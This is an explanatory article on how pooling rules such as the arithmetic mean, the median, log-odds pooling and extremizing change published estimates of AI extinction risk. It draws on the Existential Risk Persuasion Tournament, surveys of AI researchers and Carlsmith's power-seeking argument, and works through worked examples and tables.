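# How pooling rules change published estimates of AI extinction risk

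## What is being combined and why the method matters

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction rest on judgment, because there are no past cases to count. Researchers ask people for their probabilities and combine them into one using a formula called a pooling rule. The figure in a headline is usually the output of such a rule. The individual probabilities may differ by factors of a thousand or more, and when they do, the result depends heavily on the rule.

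The choice of pooling rule can greatly change an estimate of AI extinction risk. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants estimated the risk of human extinction from AI and from other causes. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, converted each answer on AI into a risk per year and pooled the results in several ways. The ordinary average was 0.120% a year. Averaging on a logarithmic scale gave 0.00548% a year, about 22 times lower. Grilo calculated both figures from the same individual answers, so the pooling rule accounts for the whole gap. He cautions, however, that the estimates of the tournament's optimists and pessimists differ much more than the results of any two rules he tried.

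### Probability, odds and log-odds

A probability runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), so 20% means one chance in five. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. At 20% the odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 20% corresponds to ln 0.25, about −1.39. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1% and 0.01% are two orders of magnitude apart.

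| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 0.01% | 0.000100 | −9.21 |
| 0.0001% | 0.00000100 | −13.82 |

When a probability is small, the odds nearly equal it, so each tenfold drop in the probability lowers the log-odds by about 2.3. If a forecaster lowers an answer from 0.01% to 0.0001%, the answer changes by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and an average of probabilities hardly changes. On the log-odds scale, the same revision is a drop of 4.6, as large as a drop from 50% to 1%.

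Two invented answers are enough to reproduce the gap that Grilo found. If one person says 20% and another says 0.01%, the arithmetic mean (the ordinary average of the probabilities) is about 10%, while the log-odds pool (the probability corresponding to the average log-odds) is about 0.5%. The mean is roughly half the higher answer and would hardly change if the second person had said one in a billion, but the log-odds pool would fall a long way. If the two people had said 20% and 40%, the rules would have given similar results, 30% and 29%. The choice of rule therefore matters little for most everyday forecasts but a lot for extinction, where some people answer in tens of percent and others in millionths.

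### Who gives the answers

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run questions), and the rest were experts on the risks concerned. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, each participant gave a probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes four months of discussion in which participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

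Surveys of AI researchers reach far more people and take far less of their time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, the third in a series that began in 2016. Those who received the extinction questions typed in a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The work later appeared in a journal under the names of Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues.

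The remaining answers come from people who reviewed one long argument. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided the case for concern into six premises about the period up to 2070. The premises are that (1) it becomes feasible to build capable, planning AI systems; (2) people have strong incentives to build them; (3) safe versions are much harder to make than dangerous ones that still look attractive; (4) some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage; (5) this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. The probability of each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones hold, and the product of the six probabilities is the overall risk. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith wrote the report, invited reviewers to give their own probabilities,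 and the forecasting company Good Judgment later collected answers from 21 superforecasters. These respondents gave a probability for each premise, rather than one for each date as XPT participants did.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe and disempowerment

These people did not all estimate the probability of the same event. Extinction ordinarily means that no humans remain. The XPT question uses a slightly looser definition, under which a world with 4,000 survivors would also count as extinction.

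Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. An event that billions of people survived would still count if they or their descendants had permanently lost the chance of a worthwhile future. Carlsmith also distinguishes disempowerment from catastrophe, which is why his argument needs a sixth premise. He does not assume that it is always good for humans to keep power, so a reviewer can accept that AI systems take control and still doubt that the outcome is an existential catastrophe.

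Respondents to the survey give one probability that either extinction or some forms of disempowerment will occur. A researcher who thinks killing every human is nearly impossible, but that people will quite likely lose control of their future, can therefore give a high number. A colleague who fears literal extinction can give the same number, and nobody can tell the two answers apart afterwards.

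Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of this question. One version concerns AI advances in general, another concerns human inability to control advanced AI, and the last adds a limit of 100 years. They also asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among its possible long-run effects, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, points out in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey therefore answered two differently worded questions about outcomes like extinction, and it treats the answers as checks on each other. Comparing them is a fair way to check whether the wording distorted the replies, but it cannot isolate extinction, because all four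 wordings also cover other outcomes.

| Source | Event | Deadline | Does it count if billions survive without power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2030, 2050 and 2100 | No |
| Grace and colleagues, extinction questions | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years in one version, none in the others | Yes, if permanent and severe enough |
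| Grace and colleagues, long-run effects | An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | None | The respondent decides |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe through AI systems that seek power | 2070 | Yes, if the sixth premise holds |

Hadshar describes Ord's definition as strictly broader than the XPT's, which is very nearly right. A population that fell to 4,000 and then recovered would count in the XPT but might not count for Ord, though few forecasters can have had that case in mind. In practice, a consistent person's probability of existential catastrophe by a given date should be at least as high as their probability of extinction by that date. Two published figures can therefore differ even when the forecasters agree about the future and the analysts used the same pooling rule.

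Differences in deadlines, conditions and the risks covered matter in the same way, and no pooling rule corrects for them. A probability that assumes high-level machine intelligence will be built leaves out the chance that it never is. Carlsmith's figure covers only disasters caused by AI systems that seek power.

### A summary of opinion and a best estimate of the truth

Suppose a newspaper wants to report what AI researchers think about extinction, while a government department wants to know how likely extinction is. Both may ask for "the average", but the newspaper needs a faithful summary of the researchers' answers, whatever later happens, while the department needs the best estimate of the truth. To produce that estimate, someone has to decide how much each answer reveals about the event, and the answers alone are not enough to decide this.

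The best summary of forecasters' opinions can be far from the best estimate of the risk. Two more invented forecasters both begin at 20%, then each learns a fact the other does not know and comes down to 5%. Every kind of averaging returns 5%, which summarizes their opinion accurately. But if the facts are independent pieces of evidence, 5% is too high as an estimate of the risk. Each fact cut the odds from 0.25 to about 0.053, a factor of 4.75, so a person who knew both would divide the original odds by 4.75 twice and arrive at about 1.1%. If the two forecasters had instead read the same article, 5% would still be the best estimate. The best estimates in these two cases differ by more than a factor of four even though the forecasts are identical.

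Philosophers who study pooling draw a similar distinction. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List hold that procedural grounds can justify linear pooling (averaging probabilities) but epistemic grounds cannot. Procedural grounds concern fairness among the group's members, such as giving each an equal influence on the collective figure, while epistemic grounds concern what the group has reason to believe. On epistemic grounds, they favour geometric methods (the family that includes the log-odds pool) or multiplicative ones, with the choice depending on the information behind the opinions as well as the opinions themselves. Pettigrew (2022) considers a related purpose, ascribing an opinion to the group as an agent in its own right. That purpose fits a committee that must issue one forecast, but not a reader who merely consults its members.

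The verdict against linear pooling is probably too strong for some uses. A reader who believes that exactly one of ten forecasters has the right model of AI risk, but has no idea which, should give each a one-in-ten chance of being right. The reader's own estimate is then the arithmetic mean of the ten forecasts. The log-odds pool suits a reader who sees every forecast as a noisy reading of the same evidence. Which assumption fits AI extinction is disputed, since some of the disagreement looks like noise and some looks like a clash between incompatible views of how AI will develop. Elkin and Pettigrew judge pooling strategies by the epistemic and practical goals they might serve, as well as by the formal axioms they satisfy. That seems sensible here, because no single rule is neutral.

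Grace and colleagues warn against treating their respondents' predictions as a reliable guide to objective truth. The respondents are experts in AI research but have no known skill at forecasting in general, and changes of wording that shouldn't matter can shift their answers. AI Impacts defends the survey's central finding as robust across its four questions. That consistency is good evidence that the figure describes what the respondents think, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

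The XPT faced a similar difficulty, because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster. For dates after 2030, the organisers instead judged forecasts by how well participants predicted each other's answers. Forecasters can test a pooling rule on other kinds of questions once those resolve, but they can't test it on human extinction, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened.

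### The formula, the weights and the answers admitted

Anyone who pools probabilities makes three choices, although a published figure often displays only one of them.

The formula is the visible choice in pooling. It may be the arithmetic mean, the median (the middle answer when all are in order), the log-odds pool or something more elaborate. Grilo's comparison is clear because it varies only the formula. Hadshar and the Institute chose medians for their main results.

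Weights determine how much each answer counts. Giving every person equal weight is itself a choice, and it gives more influence to whichever group the organisers recruited in larger numbers. Hadshar counts 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts on the question of extinction by 2100. If an analyst pools those 117 people as individuals, the AI experts get about a quarter of the weight. If the analyst gives the two groups equal weight, they get half. The data don't determine which division is right, so the analyst has to say whether the pooled estimate should represent individuals or the two groups' perspectives, or else find a reason to trust one group more.

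A pooled estimate also depends on which answers are included, and some of that selection happens before the analysis begins. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took the survey. Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but people who did not respond have no influence under any formula. Carlsmith's reviewers took part by invitation. Carlsmith revised his own overall estimate a year after he released the report, so an analyst who includes him must decide which of his figures to use.

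An analyst can recompute the result under any formula and any weights if the original researchers released the individual answers. If they released only a mean, a median and a measure of spread, the analyst has to assume a shape for the distribution of answers. The recomputed result is then an approximation, which may be poor at the low end, where the log-odds pool is most sensitive.

The choice of pooling method also affects how much it matters which answers are included. Seven of the 163 XPT answers on AI extinction were exactly zero. Grilo excluded them as unreasonable, though he supposed the respondents meant an astronomically small number. Putting the zeros back would lower his arithmetic mean by only about 4%. Under log-odds pooling, however, a single zero included at face value would make the pooled probability zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

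## How each pooling rule works

Suppose five people estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and they answer 0.0001%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. Real respondents' answers vary about as widely. The arithmetic mean of the five answers is 12.2%, the median is 1% and the log-odds pool is 0.41%. An analyst can then extremize the log-odds pool, which means moving it further from a starting probability. This can lower the estimate to 0.026% or raise it to 2.5%, depending on the starting probability, which can't be calculated from the answers.

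### The formulas and a worked example

Write the individual probabilities as p₁ to pₙ and their weights as w₁ to wₙ. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so with equal weights each is 1/n, here one fifth. The arithmetic mean is the weighted sum of the probabilities:

M = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The mean of the five forecasts is (0.000001 + 0.001 + 0.01 + 0.1 + 0.5)/5, or 12.2%. The 50% forecast makes up 82% of the sum. If the other four forecasts were all zero, the mean would still be 10%.

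The median is the answer that takes the total weight past one half when the weights are added from the lowest answer up. Here it is 1%. If an answer brings the total to exactly one half, analysts usually average it with the next answer up.

A trimmed mean is a compromise between the mean and the median. The analyst drops the k lowest and the k highest answers and averages the rest:

T = (p₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + p₍ₙ₋ₖ₎)/(n − 2k)

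The bracketed subscripts number the answers from lowest to highest. With unequal weights, the analyst removes the same share of the total weight from each end and takes the weighted mean of what remains. Dropping the lowest and highest answers in the example leaves 0.1%, 1% and 10%, which average 3.7%.

The geometric mean multiplies where the arithmetic mean adds:

G = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ

With five equal weights, G is the fifth root of the product of the answers, 0.35%. The five people's implied chances of avoiding extinction are 99.9999%, 99.9%, 99%, 90% and 50%, and the geometric mean of these, H, is 85.05%. G and H should add up to 100%, because extinction either happens or it doesn't, but they add up to only 85.4%. An analyst who pooled the survival probabilities and subtracted the result from 100% would report a risk of about 15%, more than forty times as high as G.

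Renormalizing removes the conflict. Divide G by G + H, so that the two pooled figures add up to 100%, and the pooled risk becomes 0.41%. This is the log-odds pool. To see why, divide G by H, which pairs each pᵢ with its own 1 − pᵢ:

G/H = (p₁/(1 − p₁))^w₁ × … × (pₙ/(1 − pₙ))^wₙ

The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the odds. Call it O. Odds of O correspond to a probability of O/(1 + O), which equals G/(G + H). Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted average of the log-odds:

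L = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

The pooled probability is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), where L is the average log-odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes the rule in three equivalent ways, as a rescaled geometric mean of probabilities, a geometric mean of odds and an average of log-odds. In the example, the five log-odds are −13.82, −6.91, −4.60, −2.20 and 0. Their average is −5.50, which corresponds to odds of 0.00407 and a probability of 0.41%.

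Extremizing takes the pooled log-odds L and moves them away from a starting point with log-odds L₀ by a factor γ:

L* = L₀ + γ(L − L₀)

When γ is 1, the formula leaves L unchanged. If the starting point is even odds (50%), L₀ is zero and the formula reduces to γL. With γ = 1.5, the example's log odds of −5.50 then become −8.25, a probability of 0.026%.

The table shows how each rule responds when one of the five people changes their mind.

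| Rule | Original five | Lowest answer cut to a thousandth | Highest answer raised to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.2% | 12.2% | 20.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Geometric mean, not renormalized | 0.35% | 0.087% | 0.39% |
| Log-odds pool | 0.41% | 0.10% | 0.63% |
| Log-odds pool extremized from 50%, γ = 1.5 | 0.026% | 0.0033% | 0.050% |

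Cutting the lowest of the five answers from one in a million to one in a billion divides the log-odds pool's odds by the fifth root of 1,000, about 4, but lowers the arithmetic mean by only 0.00002 percentage points. Raising the top answer from 50% to 90% multiplies the pool's odds by the fifth root of nine, about 1.55, and adds eight percentage points to the mean.

Giving an answer more weight has the same effect as repeating it. If the 50% answer counts double, its weight is one third and each other answer's is one sixth. The arithmetic mean then rises from 12.2% to 18.5%, and the log-odds pool from 0.41% to 1.0%. The median rises from 1% to 5.5%, the midpoint between 1% and 10%, because half the weight is now at or below 1% and the other half is at or above 10%.

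### The case for averaging probabilities

The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean with an example in which one expert says 1% and another says 10%. A reader who doesn't know which expert to trust gets 5.5% from the mean and 3.2% from the log-odds pool.

The difference is larger when one expert is extremely confident. If one engineer gives a bridge a 50% chance of collapsing tonight and another gives it one in a trillion, the log-odds pool is one in a million and the arithmetic mean is 25%. A driver who relied on the log-odds pool would cross, but a driver who thinks there is even a modest chance that the first engineer is right should stay off the bridge, which fits the arithmetic mean. When an outcome is catastrophic, a high estimate that might be right deserves attention even if other people confidently reject it.

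The mean also gives the same result whether an analyst merges outcomes before or after pooling. Suppose two forecasters divide the future into extinction, permanent disempowerment without extinction, and neither. The log-odds pool generalizes to three outcomes by taking the geometric mean of the forecasters' probabilities for each outcome, then rescaling the results to add up to 100%.

| | Extinction | Disempowerment | Neither |
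|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 10% | 1% | 89% |
| Second forecaster | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Arithmetic mean | 5.5% | 5.5% | 89% |
| Log-odds pool, rescaled | 3.3% | 3.3% | 93.4% |

Both forecasters give an 11% chance of one bad outcome or the other. If the analyst merges the two outcomes before pooling, every averaging rule returns 11%. If the analyst pools each outcome separately and then adds the results, the arithmetic mean still gives 11%, but the log-odds pool gives 6.6%. Some surveys on AI risk combine extinction and disempowerment in one question, while the XPT did not, so under log-odds pooling, part of the gap between two such studies can come from how the organisers divided the outcomes.

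Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) write in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that, when there are more than two outcomes, the mean is the only pooling rule that both keeps a probability everyone agrees on and makes each outcome's pooled probability depend only on the probabilities people gave that outcome. They credit the proof to Aczél and Wagner.

The usual objection to the arithmetic mean is that the result depends on whether the analyst pools before or after accounting for new evidence, which seems arbitrary. Suppose all five forecasters read a report that they agree is ten times as likely to appear in a world headed for extinction as in one that isn't. Each of them multiplies their odds by ten. Their revised answers are roughly 0.001%, 1%, 9%, 53% and 91%, with an arithmetic mean of 30.7%. But an analyst who had already pooled the original answers to 12.2%,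 and then multiplied those odds by ten, would get 58.2%.

The mean produces this inconsistency only if the weights stay fixed. If each weight is the probability that a forecaster has the right model, the report should change the weights too, because it is less surprising to people who expected extinction. Updating all five weights by Bayes' rule raises the weight of the person who began at 50% from 20% to 52%, and the new weighted mean is 58.2%, the same figure the analyst reached by pooling first. In practice the weights usually do stay fixed, because analysts who publish an unweighted mean rarely intend the equal weights as probabilities that each forecaster is right.

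### The case for averaging log-odds

Log-odds pooling with fixed weights passes the same test. The report adds ln 10, about 2.30, to everyone's log-odds and therefore to the average. The pool moves from 0.41% to 3.9% whether the analyst updates before or after pooling. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian. Neyman and Roughgarden note that other rules share it, though they consider the log-odds pool the most natural of them.

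When a forecaster updates on evidence, their new log-odds equal their old log-odds plus a term for the strength of the evidence. So if several forecasters start from the same prior (their probability before seeing any evidence), averaging their log-odds gives the log-odds a forecaster would have after starting from that prior and seeing evidence of average strength.

Neyman illustrates the advantage of log-odds pooling with a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, gives that bed a probability of 0.04% and divides the rest equally between the other two. Another expert does the same after looking under the second bed. Together, the two searches strongly suggest that the monster is under the third bed. The log-odds pool gives that bed 94.6%, while the arithmetic mean gives it only 49.98%. Each expert had a good reason to give one bed a very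 low probability, and the arithmetic mean loses most of that information.

Whether the monster resembles AI extinction depends on why some people give such low answers. Someone who answers one in a million may know of an obstacle that the others have overlooked, in which case their answer should lower the estimate. Or they may be expressing a general feeling that extinction is absurd. The log-odds pool treats both cases alike. Changing an answer from one in a million to one in a billion shifts the pooled log-odds as much as changing it from 50% to 0.1%, yet few people can tell by introspection which of the two tiny probabilities they believe. This seems to me the rule's most serious weakness for extinction questions, because it makes the result most sensitive to differences that forecasters judge least reliably.

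Neyman and Roughgarden connect the choice between the two averages to how an analyst scores forecasts. The quadratic score penalizes a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, so it treats 1% and 0.1% almost identically. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it separates them sharply if extinction happens. They prove that the arithmetic mean gives the largest guaranteed improvement over picking a forecaster at random under the quadratic score, and that the log-odds pool does so under the logarithmic score. In the five-person example, the log-odds pool beats the forecasters' average logarithmic score by 0.158 whether or not extinction happens. Analysts therefore have a reason to average log-odds if they care about the difference between 0.1% and 0.0001%, and to average probabilities if they regard both as "very unlikely".

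### Medians and trimmed means

The median protects an estimate against careless or extreme answers. Nearly half the group can give any answer without moving the median outside the range of everyone else's answers. With an odd number of equally weighted people, probabilities and log-odds also give the same median, because the same person has the middle answer on both scales. For the same reason, the median passes the test of shared evidence. If all five people's odds are multiplied by ten, the median moves from 1% to 9.2% whether the update is applied before or after pooling.

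With an even number of people, the median depends on the scale used to average the two middle answers. If those answers are 0.1% and 10%, their arithmetic mean is 5.05% and their log-odds pool is 1.0%, and an analyst could defend either as the median.

The drawback of this stability is that the median depends very little on how far apart the forecasts are. In the example, the median would stay at 1% even if the two lowest forecasters both moved to 0.9%, or the two highest to 99%. In a group split between sceptics near zero and pessimists near 20%, the median can jump from one camp to the other when a few people join or leave.

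The median for two outcomes combined can also differ from the sum of their separate medians. Suppose three forecasters give extinction and disempowerment probabilities of 10% and 1%, 1% and 10%, and 1% and 1%. The median is 1% for each outcome, so a reader who added the published medians would get 2%. But the forecasters' totals for the two outcomes are 11%, 11% and 2%, with a median of 11%.

Trimming removes the most extreme answers and averages the rest, so the result still depends on how large the remaining answers are. On extinction questions, trimming both ends equally can still lower the mean sharply. Dropping one person from each end of the example cuts the mean from 12.2% to 3.7%, almost entirely because it removes the 50% answer. The lowest answer contributed practically nothing to the mean. The analyst also has to choose how much to trim, and with answers this skewed, each further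 step can change the result a great deal.

### Extremizing and shared evidence

Every rule so far returns a figure within the range of the forecasters' answers. The best estimate can fall outside that range when forecasters hold different evidence, as in the earlier case of two people who each came down from 20% to 5% after learning separate facts. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015) give a simpler example in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it has two heads. Each sees the coin land heads once and correctly answers 2/3. The best combined estimate is 2/3 if they watched the same flip, but 4/5 if they watched separate flips.

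In log-odds, each flip adds ln 2 to a starting value of zero. The right pool is twice the average of the two forecasts if the forecasters saw separate flips, because ln 2 is then added twice, and just the average if they saw the same flip. It is impossible to tell from the forecasts alone which case applies.

Satopää and colleagues also draw on a proof by Ranjan and Gneiting that averaging produces under-confident estimates even when the forecasters are well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. This proof gives extremizing a theoretical basis, and Neyman adds that extremizing has also improved pooled forecasts in practice, citing work in which doubling the average log-odds performed well. Those results come from questions with known outcomes, where forecasters may have less evidence in common than people who have read the same arguments about AI.

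If n forecasters have entirely independent evidence and a common prior, the exact factor is n. In the five-person example, a factor of five applied from even odds gives a probability of about one in a trillion, a million times lower than the most optimistic person's answer. Few readers would accept that figure, which suggests that the five are far from having independent evidence and a shared prior of 50%.

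The starting point can matter as much as the factor. For the two people who each lowered their estimate from 20% to 5% based on separate facts, applying a factor of two from a starting point of 20% gives the right answer, 1.1%. Applying it from even odds gives 0.28%, which is too low because it counts their shared prior twice. The next table applies a factor of 1.5 to the five-person pool of 0.41% from several starting points.

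| Starting point | Extremized estimate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.026% |
| 10% | 0.078% |
| 1% | 0.26% |
| 0.1% | 0.82% |
| 0.01% | 2.5% |

Extremizing lowers the estimate if the base rate is above 0.41% and raises it if the base rate is below. An analyst who considers extinction rare and uses a base rate of 0.01% would read 0.41% as a sign that the forecasters have found evidence of danger, and would raise the figure. Past frequencies can supply a base rate for weather or elections, but for AI extinction the analyst has to choose one, and in this table the choice changes the result about a hundredfold.

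*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) looks for an extremizing factor that performs tolerably however much the experts' evidence overlaps, provided that each additional expert's information is worth less the more an analyst already has. It studies ordinary averages of numerical forecasts, judged by squared error, with a known prior. The factor that gives the best guarantee approaches √3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. With five experts, choosing one at random guarantees 20% of the improvement over the prior that someone with all the experts' information could achieve. Averaging guarantees 33.6%, and averaging and then extremizing guarantees 41.2%.

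These guarantees give only limited support for extremizing extinction forecasts. Neyman and Roughgarden found that no method improves much on plain averaging when the prior is unknown. They also proved that no fixed factor does well both when experts have the same evidence and when they have independent evidence. The factor of 1.73 was derived for a different calculation than extremizing log-odds.

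### Matching the rule to the situation

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) start from how the forecasts arose, whereas most arguments for a pooling rule appeal to a property it satisfies. They set up artificial situations in which two sources each report a number about the same yes/no question. For each, they derived the correct combined probability, checked it with at least 100,000 simulated rounds, and measured how much a forecaster would lose by using another rule.

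The arithmetic mean is exactly right when a question has two possible meanings and each source gives the probability under one of them, because only one meaning applies. If two sources instead start at 50% and see independent evidence, multiplying their odds is exact, so two reports of 80% combine to 94%. Multiplying the odds is the same as averaging the log-odds and then extremizing from even odds by a factor of two.

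The log-odds pool without extremizing is exact when both sources report the same evidence. It is also exact when their evidence is independent but each reports log-odds twice as large as its evidence justifies, because averaging halves each figure and adds the halves. Similarly, five independent sources that started from even odds would each have to report log-odds five times as large as their evidence justifies for the pool to be exact.

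Tammet and colleagues measured losses in bits per round. They imagined a gambler who splits a stake between the two outcomes according to the pooled probability. Gaining one bit means doubling the money.

| Situation | Loss from arithmetic mean | Loss from log-odds pool | Loss from multiplying odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only one of two alternative cases applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
| Independent evidence, starting from 50% | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
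| Independent evidence, both sources double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

A loss of 0.089 bits per round leaves the gambler, after ten rounds, with about 54% as much money as one who used the right rule. Multiplying odds is the riskiest of the three rules when its assumptions fail. Using either average when the other is right loses little, and in the first situation the log-odds pool does almost as well as the mean.

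That near-tie disappears when forecasts are as far apart as those on extinction. Suppose exactly one of the two earlier answers, 20% and 0.01%, comes from the right model, and each is equally likely to be that one. The correct probability is then about 10%. Using the log-odds pool of 0.5% instead would lose 0.30 bits by the same measure, about 150 times the average loss in the simulation.

Tammet and colleagues also varied the extremizing factor. With two sources, the best factor was 2 when their evidence was separate, 1 when it was shared, and 4 when they reported only half of their justified log-odds. When each source had one shared and one private observation, the best factor was 1.2, which still left a loss of 0.044 bits. No constant factor could be right in every round, because the right adjustment depended on what the sources had seen in that round. When one source exaggerated and the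 other understated, giving them different weights worked best, which is one reason to weight forecasters by their past accuracy.

Another of their results explains why ordinary tests of forecasting often fail to separate the rules. With two forecasts, the arithmetic mean, the log-odds pool and multiplied odds all exceed 50% exactly when the forecasts add up to more than 100%, so all three get the same score on a test that only counts correct yes/no calls. But decisions about extinction rarely depend on whether the risk exceeds 50%. A government might act at 1% or 0.1%, where the rules often disagree.

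The simulations use two sources and a known mechanism. They show which assumptions justify each rule, but not which assumptions hold for AI forecasters. Tammet and colleagues leave that as an empirical question.

Tests on real forecasts with known outcomes offer only modest help in choosing between pooling rules. Neyman reports that log-odds pooling has typically beaten the arithmetic mean on real data. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference when combining forecasts from 1,121 pairs of language models. The arithmetic mean was at least as accurate as both members in 66% of pairs, and the log-odds pool in 61%. The log-odds pool came within 5% of the error of the best single model in its group in 33% of pairs, compared with 31% for the arithmetic mean. Such tests involve few events as improbable as those on which extinction forecasters disagree,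 so they can't show which rule handles a one-in-a-million forecast correctly.

### Answers of exactly 0 or 100%

A single answer of 100% makes the log-odds pool 100%, just as a single zero makes it zero, however many people disagree. This happens because the log-odds of 100% are plus infinity. If the group contains both answers, the pool is undefined, because the formula adds plus and minus infinity.

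Taken literally, an answer of zero means that no evidence could ever change the person's mind. Few people who answer zero mean that, but a probability of zero has no finite log-odds, so the analyst has to replace it with a small positive number before using the log-odds pool.

Analysts can drop the zeros, replace them with a small positive number, or adopt a convention for the pooled result. Peng and colleagues' rule returns 0% if the group includes a 0% but no 100%, 100% if it includes a 100% but no 0%, and 50% if it includes both. This works in a computer program, but it would let one XPT participant set the tournament's estimate to zero.

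Suppose the lowest of the five answers had been 0 instead of 0.0001%. Dropping that answer gives a log-odds pool of 3.2%. Replacing it with one in a million gives 0.41%, with one in a billion 0.10%, and with one in a trillion 0.026%. The highest of these estimates is more than 100 times the lowest, although the other four answers are the same in each case.

A single zero matters less in a larger group. If one person in a hundred answers zero, making the floor that replaces the zero a thousand times smaller reduces the pooled odds by only about 7%. If ten people answer zero, the same change halves the pooled odds. An analyst should therefore report the number of zeros and try more than one floor.

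### Bounds on a mean from published quantiles

Many studies publish a median but no mean. A reader who wants to compare means can work out only a range from the median alone. If a large survey reports a median of 5%, the mean could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%. It would be 2.5% if half the respondents said 0% and the rest said 5%, and 52.5% if half said 5% and the rest said 100%.

Additional quantiles (values below which a stated share of the answers fall) narrow the range. Imagine that the survey also reports that a quarter of the answers are at or below 1% and a quarter are at or above 20%. For the lowest possible mean, place each quarter of the respondents at the bottom of its interval:

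(0% + 1% + 5% + 20%)/4 = 6.5%

For the highest, place each quarter at the top:

(1% + 5% + 20% + 100%)/4 = 31.5%

The range is now 25 percentage points wide instead of 50. Any quartiles would give the same width, because the inner values appear in both sums and cancel. With all nine deciles, which divide the answers into tenths, the range shrinks to 10 points. These bounds hold for any distribution.

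Quantiles do not limit the log-odds pool to a comparable degree. If the median is 5%, the lower half of the respondents could have answered one in a million or one in a trillion, and the pool could be arbitrarily close to zero. The upper half could also have answered so close to 100% that the pool was close to 100% too. Even if the analyst assumes that every answer lay between 0.0001% and 99%, the pool could be anywhere from 0.023% to 70%.

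## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as one pool of individuals

The XPT is unusually good for testing pooling rules because the organisers released the participants' individual answers. If every participant counts equally, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is about 1%, the log-odds pool is about 0.4%, and the arithmetic mean is between 4% and 8.4%. These figures are approximations from summary statistics that Grilo recomputed from the individual answers, and they exclude seven people who answered zero. Including those seven can cut the log-odds pool by more than half.

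### How the tournament worked

The Institute's full report counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. The post by Hadshar and the Institute swaps the two numbers, but its own table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI extinction question, which is impossible if only 80 took part.

Of the 80 experts, 32 were on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. Grilo had 163 answers to the AI extinction question, 88 from superforecasters and 75 from experts, of whom 29 were AI experts. A pool that counts every person equally is 54% superforecasters, 18% AI experts and 28% experts on other subjects, so more than four-fifths of its weight comes from people who do not specialise in AI.

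The participants first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and new forecasts. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, at the end of the fourth stage. The tournament covered 59 questions, so participants had to divide their attention between AI extinction and many other questions.

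Before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) pointed out that feedback on accuracy arrives slowly in this field and that good short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. The organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers and gave prizes for well-argued written reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* also describes teams competing for monetary prizes.

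The extinction question did not tell participants to assume that advanced AI would exist, so a low answer can reflect a belief that advanced AI is harmless or that it is a long way off. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI able to replace human labour entirely, would arrive by 2070. The median among the 78 superforecasters who replied rose from 0.225% to 1%. Doubts about timing explain part of their low estimates, but 1% is still low.

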